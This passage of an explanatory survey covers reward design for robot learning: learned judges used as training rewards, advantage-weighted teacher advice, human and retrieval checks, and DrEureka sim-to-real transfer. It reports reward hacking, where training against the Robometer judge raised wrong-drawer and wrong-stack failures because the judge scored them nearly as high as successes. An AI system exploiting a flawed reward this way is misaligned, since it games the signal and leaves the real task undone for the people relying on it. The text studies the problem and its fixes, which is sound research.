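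Two common checks would have missed the problem: whether task success rises during training, and whether the judge can tell successes from failures. Task success did rise, and a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved very little, and a success outscored a wrong-object failure only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises distance from the starting policy π₀. The best policy under these conditions gives an episode τ a probability of

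$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where *r* is the judge's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-object failures 0.61. The overall average was 0.32, which puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. If every episode scored the average for its kind, then with β = 0.5, an arbitrary choice, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. Both replace attempts that achieved little, even though the judge ranks successes slightly higher.

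Under a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Luo and colleagues tested this rule on a task where the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. Using only the starting policy's behaviour, they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training with Robometer raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and lowered it from 18% to zero in the other two.

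The drawer policies behaved the same way on a real robot arm, where Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials for each reward. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the completion signal. The gap between the two rewards is 14.2 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25, so the evidence that the effect exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

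Liang and colleagues argue that a judge needs to be most accurate when its scores are used as a training reward, because training keeps pushing the policy towards behaviour that the judge wrongly scores highly.

### Letting rewards correct the advice

Environment reward brings the outcome back into training, but a teacher can still hold the student back. Suppose the student trains in building B with a loss like LLM4Teach's, and the teacher gives each button a probability of 0.5. If *p* is the probability that the student presses the right button, the best compromise maximises

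$$p - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = p + \frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)$$

The student presses the correct button only 52.5% of the time when the weight λ on the teacher's guidance is 10, compared with about 95% when λ = 0.1 and 100% when λ = 0. Because LLM4Teach reduces this weight during training, the reward eventually outweighs the teacher's guidance. Learning from the reward requires environment steps, including wrong presses, which can be expensive or dangerous outside a simulator. It also requires a reliable signal of success.

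Fading out the teacher's advice weakens good and bad advice equally. In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) propose weighting each piece of advice by how much it helps the student. They note that a good action for the teacher can be a bad one for the student. For example, a teacher might recommend a shortcut between two patches of lava. A skilled player could get through, but the student would fall in.

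Their measure is the advantage. Let *Q*ˢ(*h*, *a*) be the student's expected reward if it takes action *a* after history *h* and then continues with its own policy. Let *V*ˢ(*h*) be its expected reward if it chooses this action by itself too. The advantage is the difference:

$$A^S(h,a) = Q^S(h,a) - V^S(h)$$

The student's updated policy *S*_θ then maximises the average over its own episodes of

$$\sum_a T(a\mid h)\, A^S(h,a)\, \log S_\theta(a\mid h)$$

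where *T* is the teacher's distribution. Ordinary distillation uses the same sum without the advantage.

Suppose the teacher gives the left button a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.3, but the right button opens the door. A student that chooses at random has an expected reward of 0.5. The advantage is −0.5 for the left button and +0.5 for the right one, so the weights in the sum are −0.35 and +0.15. The student becomes more likely to choose the right button, although the teacher prefers the left.

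Measuring the advantage directly would mean trying every suggested action and playing each episode to the end. Sabbaghi and colleagues estimate it from ordinary episodes instead. For a single step with reward *R*, the estimate of the sum is

$$(R-b)\left[\frac{T(a)}{S(a)}\log S_\theta(a) - \sum_{a'} T(a')\log S_\theta(a')\right]$$

Here *a* is the action the student took, *S* is its policy at that time, and *b* is the average reward of other attempts. If *b* is 0.5, pressing either button gives −0.35 log *S*_θ(left) + 0.15 log *S*_θ(right). In longer tasks, the estimate is correct only on average, and a large ratio *T*/*S* can make it erratic, so Sabbaghi and colleagues cap the ratio at 4.

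The paper also shows that ordinary distillation can lower the student's reward even when the teacher is better at the task, and that adding a reinforcement learning loss doesn't guarantee an improvement. The main limitation of the paper's method is that it needs some successful attempts. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the update is zero.

In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the method beat the other training methods by 2.4 points on one set of mathematics problems and 3.3 points on another. Ordinary distillation did better on one of the programming benchmarks. All the students were language models, so these results don't show how well advantage weighting would work for a small control policy.

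### People, records and fresh observations

A person can supply facts that a judge lacks or ignores. Luo and colleagues turned their rule into a check that requires one round of episodes from the starting policy. Someone labels each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, then compares the judge's average scores across the three labels. The check took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and in seven it did so before training. But it can only find failures the starting policy already makes, and training may create new ones.

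People can also correct the judge. *Physical AI* describes HIL-SERL, a robot training system that learns to recognise success from examples and receives more examples to correct its errors. This adapts the judge to new behaviour, but someone has to keep finding the errors.

In simulation, Luo and colleagues found a fix that requires no labels. After each episode, they return every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, render the images again and score the new images with Robometer. A wrongly opened upper drawer appears closed in these images, so opening it no longer helps the score. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. On the real arm, the resulting policy opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Rendering the images again without moving the objects did not solve the problem. The fix requires full control of the simulator,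 so it cannot score training episodes on a physical robot.

Preferences about how a robot should behave are harder to recover. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three robot reward models with people's rankings of real attempts. The models agreed with people in 72% to 77% of comparisons on picking up and placing objects, but in only 52% to 62% on tool use, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot was supposed to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards.

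Tian and colleagues then added records of past failures to the prompt of one of these judges, which used GPT-5. For each task, they retrieved the evaluators' comments and had a language model summarise the typical mistakes. They also tried adding real videos of such mistakes, which improved agreement with people and reduced serious false positives. Adding these records gives a judge information about what people dislike without retraining it, but recording failures takes robot time and can damage equipment.

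Retrieval can also solve the button problem. If the prompt includes a maintenance record showing that the right button opens the door in building B, the teacher's input differs from its input in building A. The record has to exist and be up to date, because one made before a rewiring would lead the teacher to give wrong advice with more confidence.

Fresh observations avoid the problem of outdated records, but they help only if they contain the missing fact. In *DexSim2Real* (2026), a vision-language model compares simulated images with photographs of the real robot and scores how realistic the simulated images look. The system uses the scores to choose ranges for the simulator's lighting, mass and friction (0.3 to 1.2, for example). Photographs are good evidence about lighting but weak evidence about friction, because a slippery table and a rough one can look the same.

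### From simulation to a real robot

Domain randomisation trains a policy for conditions that nobody can measure in full, such as the friction of every floor. The simulator draws friction, mass and other physical quantities from chosen ranges, and the policy learns to cope with all of them. If the ranges are too narrow, the real values may fall outside them, and if they are too wide, the policy may not learn at all.

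Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, used a language model to choose both the reward and these ranges. With *M* for the simulator, *M*\* for the real world, 𝒯 for the randomisation and 𝒜 for the learning algorithm, the aim is

$$\max_{\mathcal{T},\,R}\; F_{M^*}\big(\mathcal{A}(M,\mathcal{T},R)\big)$$

The difficulty is that training uses only *M*, while the fitness *F* depends on *M*\*. DrEureka works in four steps:

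1. A Eureka search writes the reward code, but the prompt also asks for safe behaviour, such as smooth and stable movement. Without this instruction, the search can favour rewards that strain the motors, because strain costs nothing in the simulator.
2. A program takes the resulting policy and varies one physical quantity at a time, leaving the others at their default values. It records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
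3. The language model reads these limits, decides which quantities to randomise, and proposes several sets of narrower ranges.
4. A new policy trains on each set, and the researchers test the policies on the real robot.

Suppose the first policy can walk with friction values of 0.5, 1 and 2 but falls at 0.1 and 5. The limits are then 0.5 and 2. These limits describe what the policy can handle in the simulator, so they contain no information about the real floor. Varying one quantity at a time can also miss combinations, such as a slippery floor with a heavy load.

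Ma and colleagues tested DrEureka on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. On real terrain, DrEureka's policies walked 34% faster and 20% further than policies trained with a human-designed reward and ranges. In a second task, a robot hand turned a cube, and the best DrEureka policy made nearly 300% more rotations than the policy based on human design. This comparison favours DrEureka because it uses the best of several DrEureka policies. In a third task, which had no earlier human design, the Go1 balanced on a real yoga ball for minutes.

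The Go1's policy receives a history of its past observations and actions as well as the current ones. This history can supply some of the information that randomisation leaves undetermined. If the robot slipped on its last few steps, the history contains evidence about the floor, just as a door that is closed after the first press is evidence about the wiring.

Both the safety instruction and the physical limits seem to matter. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that with a reward from Eureka but no randomisation or safety instruction, the real robot had a forward speed of zero. Without the limits from the second step, 15 of 16 sets of ranges led to policies that were jerky or unsafe on the robot.

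The simulator could not replace the final trials on the robot. Each policy had trained on its own ranges, so the simulated scores were not comparable, and Ma and colleagues kept all the policies for testing on the robot. These trials include real friction, delay and wear without anyone having to measure them, but they take time, and a bad policy can break the robot.
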